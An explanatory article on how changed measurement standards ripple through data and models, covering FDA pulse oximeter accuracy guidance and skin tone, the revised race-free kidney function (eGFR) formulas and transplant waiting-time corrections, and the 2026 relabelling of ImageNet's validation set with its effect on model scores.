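The FDA first warned about the accuracy of oximeters in February 2021 and issued draft guidance on them on 7 January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers test each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood value. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls to about 70%.

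Researchers would assess skin tone in two ways. One is the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades that a person compares with the volunteer's forehead. At least a quarter of the volunteers must come from each of three bands (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). The other is the individual typology angle (ITA), which comes from an instrument that measures the skin's lightness L* and yellowness b*:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees.

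Light skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53°, while dark skin with L* = 30 and b* = 12 has an angle of −59°. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest band must have an angle of −50° or lower, so a manufacturer can't fill the band with people near its lighter end.

A device would have to pass three tests. Its overall root mean square error, which the industry calls Arms, must be below 3 points. The difference in average error between any two Monk bands must be less than 1.5 points when the blood value is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The same two limits apply to the difference in average error associated with a 100-degree change in ITA. For each test, the whole 95% confidence interval must be within the limit.

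The tests by skin tone are necessary because a biased device can still pass the first test, which is based on Arms. The oximeter described earlier reads 3 points too high for one patient in five. If its other errors have a standard deviation of 2, its Arms is √(2² + 0.2 × 3²), or about 2.4, which is low enough to pass.

The number of volunteers matters more than the number of pairs, because repeated readings from one finger tend to have similar errors. Suppose the average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 38 people in each band, the 95% interval for a difference between two bands is about ±0.7 points. With two dark-skinned and eight light-skinned volunteers, it would be ±2.3 points, which is too wide to show that any device meets the 1.5-point limit.

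The limits are fairly generous, so a device with the 0.64-point gap that Jang and Suh found between Black and White patients could pass. An FDA advisory panel proposed a stricter limit on Arms in 2022, and at least one manufacturer now does much better than 3 points. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports 1.6% for a new Philips sensor.

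A more serious objection is that healthy volunteers have good circulation, while many intensive care patients do not. The advisory panel named poor circulation as another cause of the differences in performance. For devices sold for use on patients with poor circulation, the draft suggests checking accuracy with a simulator, but it also notes that simulators are unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of saturation readings. The combination of dark skin and poor circulation could therefore go untested.

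The guidance also isn't binding, and it wouldn't cover oximeters that shops sell as wellness or sports products. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA only recommends that manufacturers test oximeters already in hospitals and submit the results.

Almost two years later, the guidance is still not final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", below the two priority lists. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, finalising it became a second-tier priority in October 2026, which means the agency will do so within the fiscal year if resources permit.

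### What new oximeters would do to old models

Manufacturers haven't waited for the final text. Besides Philips, Masimo (2026) has announced FDA clearance of a new oximetry technology, and Medtronic has announced clearance of a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. As hospitals buy these products, models trained on readings from older oximeters will start to receive different readings.

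In a made-up example, suppose the risk of death is 10% at a true saturation of 93%, 16% at 90% and 22% at 87%, and the old oximeter reads 3 points too high for one patient in five at every level. Among patients with a reading of 93%, four in five have a true saturation of 93% and the fifth has a true saturation of 90%. A model fitted on these readings predicts the average risk, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 16% = 11.2%. For the affected patient, whose true risk is 16%, that is 4.8 points too low.

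The new oximeter correctly shows 90% for that patient. The old model then predicts a risk of 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 22% = 17.2%, only 1.2 points too high. The other patients' readings don't change, so their predictions stay 1.2 points too high. The new device therefore removes most of the harm without any change to the model, and refitting the model would remove the rest. If the alert threshold is a predicted risk of 15%, though, the affected patient now triggers an alert and previously didn't. Staff should expect more alerts, mainly for patients with dark skin, and should know that these are not false alarms caused by the new equipment.

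Hospitals replace pulse oximeters gradually, so during the transition the same reading will mean different things depending on which device took it. If the records don't identify the device, a fall in readings among some patients may look like a rise in illness. The change in devices may also alter the number of patients who meet the definition of sepsis.

Better readings should also change treatment. In the old data, some patients with a true saturation of 90% died after nobody noticed that they needed oxygen. If doctors now notice and treat such patients, the risk at 90% may fall below the 16% in the example, and a model fitted on old outcomes would then overstate it. Even perfectly corrected old readings would not fix this, so developers will eventually need outcomes from patients whose doctors used the new devices.

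In the meantime, a hospital can put an old and a new pulse oximeter on two fingers of the same patient whenever staff are already drawing arterial blood. A few hundred sets of the two readings and the blood value, recorded with skin tone and device model, would show how far the new readings differ from the old ones and which are closer to the blood value.

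## Replacing a formula: the estimate of kidney function

Correcting pulse oximeter readings takes new equipment. Estimates of kidney function are easier to correct in one respect, because laboratories calculate them with a formula and can switch to another one overnight. Of the two revisions compared here, the first adjusted the formula to a change in a blood test, and the second removed the patient's race from it.

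### Why laboratories estimate it

Doctors state GFR in millilitres per minute, scaled to a body surface of 1.73 square metres so that they can compare large and small people. Measuring it takes hours. At a Paris hospital described in *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (Lahens, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues, 2026), staff inject a radioactive tracer, wait 90 minutes, and then collect urine every half hour for another three hours, taking a blood sample in the middle of each half hour.

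A creatinine test needs only one blood sample. Muscles release creatinine at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys remove it. In a stable patient the two amounts balance, so roughly

creatinine in the blood = creatinine production / GFR.

If GFR halves, creatinine doubles. But nobody measures how much creatinine a person produces, which depends mostly on muscle. A muscular man with healthy kidneys can have the same creatinine as a frail woman with kidney disease. The formulas therefore use age and sex, and for two decades also used race, to guess production. The guess is rough, and Lahens and colleagues note that demographic variables and measured GFR together typically explain only about two-thirds of the variation in the blood markers.

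### Recalibrating the creatinine test

The first formula in wide use after 1999 came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, which had 1,628 patients. With creatinine in mg/dL, its current form is

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black).

The constant was originally 186. According to *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*, the researchers had designed the formula for the Jaffe method, an old chemical test for creatinine, and the constant changed in 2005. Laboratories were then starting to calibrate their tests against a more accurate reference method, isotope dilution mass spectrometry, and the recalibrated tests gave lower readings. Keeping the old constant would have made everyone's kidneys look healthier. The new constant, 175, compensates for a fall of about 5% in measured creatinine, since 0.9485^−1.154 = 1.063,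 which is 186/175.

The test and the formula therefore had to change together. A laboratory that recalibrated its test but kept the coefficient 186 in the formula would report values 6% too high. A patient with a correct eGFR of 57 would get 60.6 and might lose a diagnosis of kidney disease.

A new constant can correct only a proportional error, and the Jaffe test's error isn't proportional. *Clinical evaluation of analytical variations in serum creatinine measurements* (Drion, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2012) uses results from 144 Dutch laboratories that tested samples of known concentration in 2009. On average, Jaffe tests read 21% too high at 52 µmol/L, 12% too high at 73 and 10% too high at 94. Each of these errors is about 10 µmol/L, so the test adds a roughly fixed amount. This happens because protein, glucose and other substances in the blood react in the test much as creatinine does,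 and calibration can't remove them. Drion and colleagues also report criticism of how the constant of 175 was derived. The researchers who converted the old readings to the new scale had dropped the fixed part of the conversion because it was not statistically significant.

To estimate the effect on patients, Drion and colleagues applied the laboratories' errors to the results of 82,424 people. Among those whose eGFR should have been between 60 and 90, a laboratory with low Jaffe readings (the 10th percentile) would have put 1.8% below 60, compared with 36.7% for one with high readings (the 90th percentile). Enzymatic tests, which react more specifically with creatinine, had much smaller average errors, but the lower enzymatic readings would still have put 30% of the people who belonged between 45 and 60 above 60.

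The change also complicates research on old records. *Towards automated identification of changes in laboratory measurement of renal function* (2014) points out that applying the current formula to stored creatinine values doesn't correct for changes in the test itself. It describes an algorithm that looks for the dates on which a laboratory changed its method. Without those dates, researchers can mistake a change in method for an improvement in a patient's kidney function.

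The older Cockcroft–Gault formula, from the mid-1970s, never got a new constant. It estimates creatinine clearance from age, weight, sex and creatinine. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* explains that laboratories no longer use the creatinine method from the original study and that no blood samples survive for retesting. Doctors still use the formula, partly because many studies of how the body handles drugs relied on it. A dosing threshold from such a study is based on that formula and the creatinine tests then in use, so switching to a more accurate formula could give some patients the wrong dose.

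### Two formulas and one patient

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a successor to the MDRD formula. *Kidney function estimation equations* gives the size of the datasets: 8,254 people for fitting it and 3,896 for validation. It includes healthy people, whose GFR the MDRD formula had underestimated. At the same measured GFR, Black participants in the American studies had higher creatinine on average, and the regression turned this into a multiplier of 1.159:

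eGFR (2009) = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black).

Scr is creatinine in mg/dL, and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The exponent α, which applies only when creatinine is below κ, is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women.

Many people explained the higher creatinine by greater average muscle mass, which critics regard as a racial stereotype. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it spent ten months comparing alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy, the availability of tests and the consequences for care. It recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a version fitted without race:

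eGFR (2021) = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female).

Here κ is the same as before, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, Scr/κ is 3.5/0.9 = 3.889. The term with α equals 1 because his creatinine is above 0.9.

| Formula | Calculation | eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, recorded as Black | 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6561 × 1.159 | 20.8 |
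| 2009, not recorded as Black | 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6561 | 17.9 |
| 2021 | 142 × 0.1960 × 0.6886 | 19.2 |

In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. This man qualifies under the 2021 formula whatever his recorded race, but under the 2009 formula he doesn't qualify if his record says he is Black.

### Deleting the coefficient or refitting the formula

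A simpler way to remove race would have been to delete the 1.159 coefficient and keep the rest of the equation unchanged. That would lower every Black patient's eGFR by 13.7% (1 − 1/1.159) and change nobody else's. Refitting the equation without race re-estimates all the coefficients, so the curve falls between the two groups.

A rough calculation shows how much each group's estimates change when race is removed from the formula. Suppose that 30% of the people in the data are Black and that the groups are otherwise alike. The gap between the groups' estimates is ln 1.159, or 0.148, on a logarithmic scale. A refitted formula without race puts everyone at the weighted average, so estimates for Black patients fall by 0.7 × 0.148 = 0.103, or 9.8%, and estimates for other patients rise by 0.3 × 0.148 = 0.044, or 4.5%.

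Refitting also changed the weight on age. For a man with a creatinine of 3.5 who isn't recorded as Black, the 2021 formula gives a value 4% higher than the 2009 formula at age 30 and 9% higher at age 80.

In *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026) calculated all three versions for 21,617 adults in HELIUS, a health study in Amsterdam. The "other" group consists of people of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, Turkish and Moroccan origin.

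| | 2009 formula | 2009, coefficient deleted | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean eGFR, African Surinamese | 103 | 89 | 92 |
| Mean eGFR, Ghanaian | 104 | 90 | 93 |
| Mean eGFR, other | 102 | 102 | 104 |
| Below 60, African Surinamese | 1.3% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Below 60, Ghanaian | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Below 60, other | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deletion would have raised the share of Black adults in the United States with an eGFR below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of about 980,000 people. Among Black veterans in the government's health system, the share would have risen from 15.5% to 26.3%. Deletion lowers the reading by 14%, which reclassifies every Black patient whose old value was between 60 and 69.5. So many people are in that range that the change can nearly double the number of diagnoses.

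Drug doses would have changed too. In the imaginary hospital that halves a drug's dose below an eGFR of 30, a Black patient whose old value was 34 would have a value of 29.3 after deletion and get half the dose. After refitting, the value would be around 31 and the dose would stay the same. Halving the dose could leave an infection or a cancer undertreated if the patient's real GFR is 34, but the full dose could be toxic if it is 29.

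Refitting the formula changes the estimates of far more people. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites a projection that the 2021 formula would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults. Public discussion has focused on Black patients, but a health system that adopts the formula must also decide what to tell people who lose their diagnosis.

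### The dispute over accuracy

Williams argues for keeping race in the formula because treatment recommendations based on the old version matched those based on directly measured GFR, for both Black and non-Black patients. The Paris data support part of this argument. Lahens and colleagues compared formulas with measured GFR in 3,838 patients, of whom 24% reported sub-Saharan African origin. The ratio of estimated to measured GFR was the same in both groups under the 2009 formula, but under the 2021 formula it was 13.6% lower in patients of African origin, or 11.8% lower after adjustment for age, illnesses and medication.

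The gap alone doesn't show which group's values were wrong. Across all patients, the 2021 formula overestimated GFR by a median of 12%. Combined with the 13.6% gap, this suggests that the formula was about right for patients of African origin and about 16% too high for everyone else. The 2009 formula was about 10% too high for both. The old formula's errors were therefore more similar across the groups, but the new formula was more accurate for the group that critics say it harms. This may not hold elsewhere, because the patients had come to the hospital for a GFR measurement and 36% had a transplanted kidney. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 formula, found in their own validation data that it gave values below measured GFR for Black patients and above it for others.

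Part of the disagreement is about fairness, which more measurements won't settle. Someone who thinks a formula should have the same average error in each racial group has a reason to prefer the 2009 version, but anyone who thinks two people with the same blood result, age and sex should get the same estimate will prefer the 2021 version, even if its average error differs between groups.

A stronger argument against the multiplier is that many characteristics besides race affect creatinine, and doctors don't adjust for most of them. In Paris, cirrhosis raised the 2021 formula's estimate by 19% relative to measured GFR, and being underweight raised it by 13%. Several such conditions together could produce errors from −50% to more than +50%. The multipliers also vary with the population studied. Kittiskulnam, Tiskajornsiri and colleagues (2020), in *The failure of glomerular filtration rate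 estimating equations among obese population*, tested a version of the MDRD formula with a multiplier of 1.129 for Thai patients. It still underestimated GFR by an average of 9 units among 240 obese Thais.

A better marker might make the multiplier unnecessary. The main candidate is cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that compared formulas with measured GFR. Formulas using only cystatin C overestimated GFR by an average of 0.5 units in Black participants (interval from an underestimate of 1.3 to an overestimate of 2.2) and underestimated it by an average of 0.1 in other participants. The errors of creatinine formulas in Black participants ranged from an overestimate of 9.0 units to an underestimate of 12.3,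 depending on the study and formula.

Patients' outcomes also provide indirect evidence. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, points out that Black patients have a higher risk of kidney failure and death than other patients with the same eGFR. The 2021 creatinine formula shrinks this difference, but formulas that include cystatin C preserve it. One explanation is that the creatinine formula understates GFR in Black patients, so the group with low values includes some healthier people.

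Cystatin C also has biases. In Paris, every formula based on it alone overestimated GFR in patients of sub-Saharan African origin and underestimated it in people with HIV, people taking corticosteroids and kidney transplant recipients. Formulas that combine creatinine and cystatin C did better where a condition pushes the two markers in opposite directions. Huisman and colleagues add that the cystatin C test is expensive and many clinics don't offer it routinely. The American task force recommended using it more widely alongside the 2021 creatinine formula. When a few units matter to a decision, such as the dose of a toxic drug, measuring GFR is still the safest option.

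### What happened to the models and rules that use eGFR

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation shows how a frozen model can rank patients as well as before while giving them different risks. For North American patients, it calculates the two-year risk as

risk = 1 − 0.975^exp(L), where

L = 0.2201 × (7.036 − age/10) + 0.2467 × (male − 0.5642) + 0.5567 × (7.222 − eGFR/5) + 0.4510 × (ln ACR − 5.137).

"Male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ACR is the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine, in mg/g. If the 60-year-old man has an ACR of 300, his risk is 22% with the old eGFR for Black patients, 29% with the old eGFR for others and 26% with the new one. A clinic that prepares patients for dialysis once their risk passes 25% would now include him whatever his race. With the old eGFR, it would have included him only if he wasn't Black.

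I.M. Matters' *Equation for kidney failure risk that excludes race shows better sensitivity, specificity* summarises a test of this equation with five CKD-EPI formulas, which used creatinine, cystatin C or both, with and without race. The study followed 3,873 Americans with chronic kidney disease, 1,631 of them Black, for an average of 9.3 years. The equation distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well with all five formulas, but it underestimated risk, especially among Black participants, whose actual two-year risk was 6.5%, against 5.5% for the others. Removing race from the creatinine formula improved calibration for Black participants, as expected, since it lowers their eGFR and so raises their predicted risk. For other patients, the 2021 formula lowers a prediction that was already somewhat too low.

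A much larger study also found that the choice of formula barely affects predictions of kidney failure but changes how many people are classed as having kidney disease. Diao, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population*, applied four formulas to the records of 1.9 million Israeli adults. The choice of formula changed the c-statistic of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation by at most 0.004. But the age-adjusted share of adults with chronic kidney disease was 8.5% with the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, 9.4% with the 2009 version, 10.1% with the MDRD formula and 10.8% with a European one. The European Renal Association's leadership has advised against adopting the American 2021 CKD-EPI formula, so the same blood test result can lead to a diagnosis of kidney disease in one country but not in another.

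Sometimes the old values are worth keeping. *Enhancing End Stage Renal Disease Outcome Prediction* (2024) built a model of kidney failure from 2009–2018 records and mainly used the 2009 formula, because that was the standard when doctors made their decisions. It then repeated the analysis with the 2021 formula. Overwriting a hospital's old eGFR values would make it harder to explain why a patient did or didn't get treatment.

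Huisman and colleagues also used SCORE2, a European model of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with an add-on for kidney disease. Among participants aged 50 to 69, the number at high or very high risk rose only from 1,919 to 1,931 when they changed the formula. They conclude that the 2009 and 2021 formulas are interchangeable for this purpose.

The net change was small because the number rose from 132 to 154 among Ghanaians but fell from 1,272 to 1,251 in the non-African groups. Mensah adds that the cohort's average age was 44 and that only 1.2% had an eGFR below 60, so few people were close enough to the cut-off to cross it. Most of those counted as having kidney disease qualified because of albumin in their urine, which the formula doesn't affect. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show which classification predicts heart disease better. In an older population,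 the same shift in eGFR would probably reclassify many more people.

At Stanford, changing the eGFR formula led to no clear increase in appointments with kidney specialists. Cusick and colleagues analysed the records of 547,194 adults from January 2019 to September 2023. After the switch, doctors referred an estimated 34 of every 10,000 Black patients to a kidney specialist each quarter, compared with an estimated 38 (interval 28 to 53) without it. The rates of specialist visits were 188 with the switch and 189 without it. A modest effect is still possible, but there is no sign of a large one. Lower eGFR values do little for patients if doctors, who can use their own judgment about referrals, don't act on them, or if the clinic is full. The study had to adjust for how many patients the clinics could see.

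Laboratories can't replace the old formula everywhere it is used. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models, when asked how to estimate GFR, often answered with race-based formulas. The models presumably learned these formulas from years of medical writing, which remains in circulation after a laboratory changes its software.

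### Backdating transplant waiting times

Replacing a formula doesn't restore the waiting time that patients lost under the old one. Waiting time strongly affects who gets a kidney in the United States, and some Black patients had started accumulating it late. In July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, banned formulas that include race. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the ban did nothing for Black patients already on the list.

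OPTN then proposed letting hospitals correct those patients' waiting times. Participation was voluntary in the original proposal, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, but the final policy made it compulsory. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, the board approved the policy unanimously in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists.

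To get the credit, a hospital had to document that a patient's eGFR was above 20 with a formula that included race and would have been 20 or lower without race. The patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that result, according to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses American transplant data. Suppose the 60-year-old man is Black and his old eGFR was falling by 2 units a year. The 2021 formula would have reached 20 when the old one gave 21.7, about ten months before he qualified. Deleting the race coefficient from the old formula would have put the date about 19 months before he qualified. The July 2022 rules allow any formula without a race variable, so the choice of formula could matter. He would also need a blood test from around the right date.

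The main evaluation is *Wait Time Modifications for Black Transplant Candidates Affected by Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, which Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports its results. The study covered 181,314 people on the waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. Waiting-time credit went to 21,119 candidates, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates with credit had received a kidney by June 2025.

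Black candidates' transplant rate then declined by 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella attributes the later flattening to the policy having given Black candidates what they were historically owed. That may be part of the explanation, but the rate fell at the same speed among all other candidates, so something else must have affected everyone.

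Kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list moves others down. The study found no significant change in the transplant rate of other candidates. They outnumber Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1, so if every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for them, their rate would have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The 95% interval extends only to a drop of 1.8, so a complete transfer is unlikely, but a partial one is possible. The growing number of transplants probably reduced any loss. Surgeons performed 54,621 kidney transplants in the two years after the July 2022 ban, up from 49,296 in the two years before (Li, 2024, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

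Li also found that the share of Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%, as one would expect if more of them reached the limit of 20 while their kidneys were still working. The effect on transplants is harder to isolate. Black patients' chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points, but Asian patients' chance rose about as much. The period after the ban also includes the backdating policy, so the report can't separate the effects of the two.

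Khazanchi told the Associated Press that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received credit. HCPLive's counts imply about 37%, presumably for a different group of candidates. Some candidates who got no credit weren't eligible, for example because nobody had diagnosed their kidney disease until they needed dialysis. Khazanchi also suspects that some hospitals had more staff to search for old test results, which might be in another health system's records.

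*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 26 had left the transplant waiting list, 26 had already received a transplant and 9 had died. Of the other 213, 109 received waiting-time credit, with a median of 1.7 years. The remaining 104 received none because the hospital didn't have the required laboratory results.

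## Relabelling a shared dataset: ImageNet and the test sets derived from it

Several teams have relabelled at least part of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which researchers have tested image-recognition models for more than a decade. Relabelling requires someone to look at every picture again, whereas a laboratory that adopts a new kidney formula can recalculate old results from the stored creatinine values.

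### How ImageNet got its labels

The version in general use, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and gives each set a short definition.

To find pictures for a category, ImageNet's creators typed its name into several image search engines. They also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Mechanical Turk workers then saw a grid of the results with the category's definition and ticked every picture that contained the object. A picture entered the dataset if enough workers ticked it.

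Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query used to find a picture set its label before any person saw it. The workers could reject a label but couldn't suggest another, and they didn't know what the other categories were. They also had instructions to ignore other objects in the picture. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard could have entered the dataset under any of those three names, depending on which search found it.

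Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five errors, or 0.3%. Later audits found far more, probably in part because they compared each label with alternatives, which can expose a wrong label that looks reasonable on its own.

Some categories were also badly defined. WordNet describes a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found domestic cats, South American wild cats and tigers under that label. Every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak. Of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", one shows a black-footed ferret and most of the others show domestic ferrets. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate categories, so a model can be marked wrong for choosing a synonym of the label.

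ImageNet became a standard because no other dataset of its size existed. PASCAL VOC, the leading competition before it, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, while ImageNet's first competition that year had 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories. More than fifty institutions took part in the ImageNet competition over the next five years. Techniques that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on other tasks, which gave people a good reason to trust the scores.

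### Why the 2012 labels stayed in use

The organisers last changed the categories in 2012, and most researchers still use the labels from that year. In 2020, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues published ReaL, a set of alternative labels for the validation images, in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 of the images in the same year, and other teams, including Northcutt and colleagues, checked parts of the set.

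These efforts didn't produce an agreed replacement for the original labels. When Kisel and colleagues compared them in 2024, 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the whole set. Each team interpreted vague categories and labelled pictures with several objects in its own way. A researcher who switched to new labels would have had to choose between several sets, and could no longer have compared results with years of published scores.

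### The 2026 relabelling

The most thorough attempt so far is ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The team trained seven annotators instead of hiring an online crowd. None of the seven was an expert in identifying animals, though some knew a lot about dogs or cars.

The annotators worked on related categories in groups, usually of about seven, so that they would see easily confused ones together. Before labelling a group, they looked through its pictures and used them to write a working definition of each category. For each image, the software suggested boxes around possible objects and displayed the 20 most likely categories according to OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The annotators, who could ignore these suggestions, drew a box around each object and gave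 it one or more labels.

Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines once and then apply them, but new problems kept appearing, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a television reflected in a mirror counts. They added tags and revised definitions in response. At first they also asked annotators to label every visible object, but annotators began zooming in on tiny socks and car wheels, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The new rule was to label whatever stands out at first sight. A second pass to apply the final rules to the earlier work is still under way, and Volkov and colleagues expect it to make only minor changes.

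Relabelling showed that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This includes 3.8% of images that contain nothing from the 1,000 categories, 5.5% that contain an object from a single category other than the labelled one, and 2.8% that contain objects from several categories, none of them the labelled one. Overall, 33.3% of images have more than one valid label.

The 12% is well below the nearly 20% from the expert review by Northcutt and colleagues, but those experts often preferred another label when the labelled object was also in the picture. ReImageNet counts the old label as correct in that case. The share of images with several labels depends even more on the labelling rules. It was 14.9% in ReaL and 21.6% in the relabelling by Tsipras and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instruction to label everything.

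### Which models gained

The table shows accuracy on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. Under the new labels, an answer is correct if it matches any of the labels for that image.

| Model | Type | Old labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48 | 74.87 | +5.39 |
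| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g | matches images with text | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |

The multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text, gained the most. EVA-02, the best model under either set of labels, gained almost nothing. SigLIP2-g overtook EfficientNetV2.

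EVA-02's result makes sense if it had learned to reproduce the old errors, and the published figures imply that it had. It matched the old label on about 43,940 images. On images whose old label was valid, it was right about 42,570 times under the new labels, a count that includes every match with a valid old label. So at least 1,370 of its matches were with wrong labels. Since 4,150 images had a wrong old label, EVA-02 gave the old wrong answer on at least 33% of them. Under the new labels, it lost those points but gained about as many on images where it had named something that was really there.

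In 44% of those 4,150 images, GPT-5.4 named an object that was present, compared with 34% for EVA-02. At least a quarter of GPT-5.4's gain came from images whose old label was valid, not from corrected errors. In those images, the model had named a different object that was also in the picture.

Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage under the old labels with pictures that show several objects, because they can learn which object the label is likely to name. Beyer and colleagues tested for this by calculating how often a model would match the old label if it chose at random among the valid ones. For "desktop computer", a random choice would match 29.9% of the time, since most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the leading models matched the old label 71.1% of the time.

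Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. People often consider the military uniform to be the main object in pictures labelled "pickelhaube". Models still predict "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are common in pictures with that label, while the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". Relying on this pattern improves a model's ImageNet score, but it is a poor way to identify the main object in a picture.

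How researchers question a multimodal model can affect its score as much as the labels do. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that relabelled 625 categories, tested GPT-4o in two ways. The model scored 70.9% under the old labels when it named the object freely and software matched its answer to the nearest category. It scored 76.4% when it received the full list of 1,000 categories, with the same matching for answers outside the list. ReImageNet's figures come from free answers, so part of the remaining 14-point gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 may be due to the test format.

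### Why the new scores don't continue the old series

Researchers can't treat the difference between a ReImageNet score and an ImageNet score from 2020 as progress, because the labels differ. A model that recognises everything in a photograph of a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, but names one of the three at random, would be right a third of the time under the old labels and always under the new ones.

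Removing the images with no valid label also raises scores. Under the old labels, GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% on all 50,000 images and 72.5% after the 1,886 images with no valid label were removed. The same removal raised EVA-02's score by 0.6 points, twelve times as much as the new labels did.

The simplest solution is to rescore old and new models on the same labels. Volkov and colleagues also offer ways to keep a single correct answer per picture. One is to use only the 31,448 images with exactly one label, on which EVA-02 scores 91.5% and SigLIP2-g 89.7%. Another is to crop the image around each object, as widely as possible without including any other labelled object. This gives 38,628 crops, on which SigLIP2-g scores 78.9% and EVA-02 77.8%. Neither test is neutral, because the first leaves out crowded scenes and the second removes context that EVA-02 learned to use from whole photographs.

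### Test sets derived from ImageNet

The many other test sets built from ImageNet depend on it in different ways. ImageNet-C consists of validation images with added blur, noise and other damage, so a wrong label on an original is also wrong on every damaged copy. Anyone who can match the copies to their originals can correct the copies' labels with ReImageNet.

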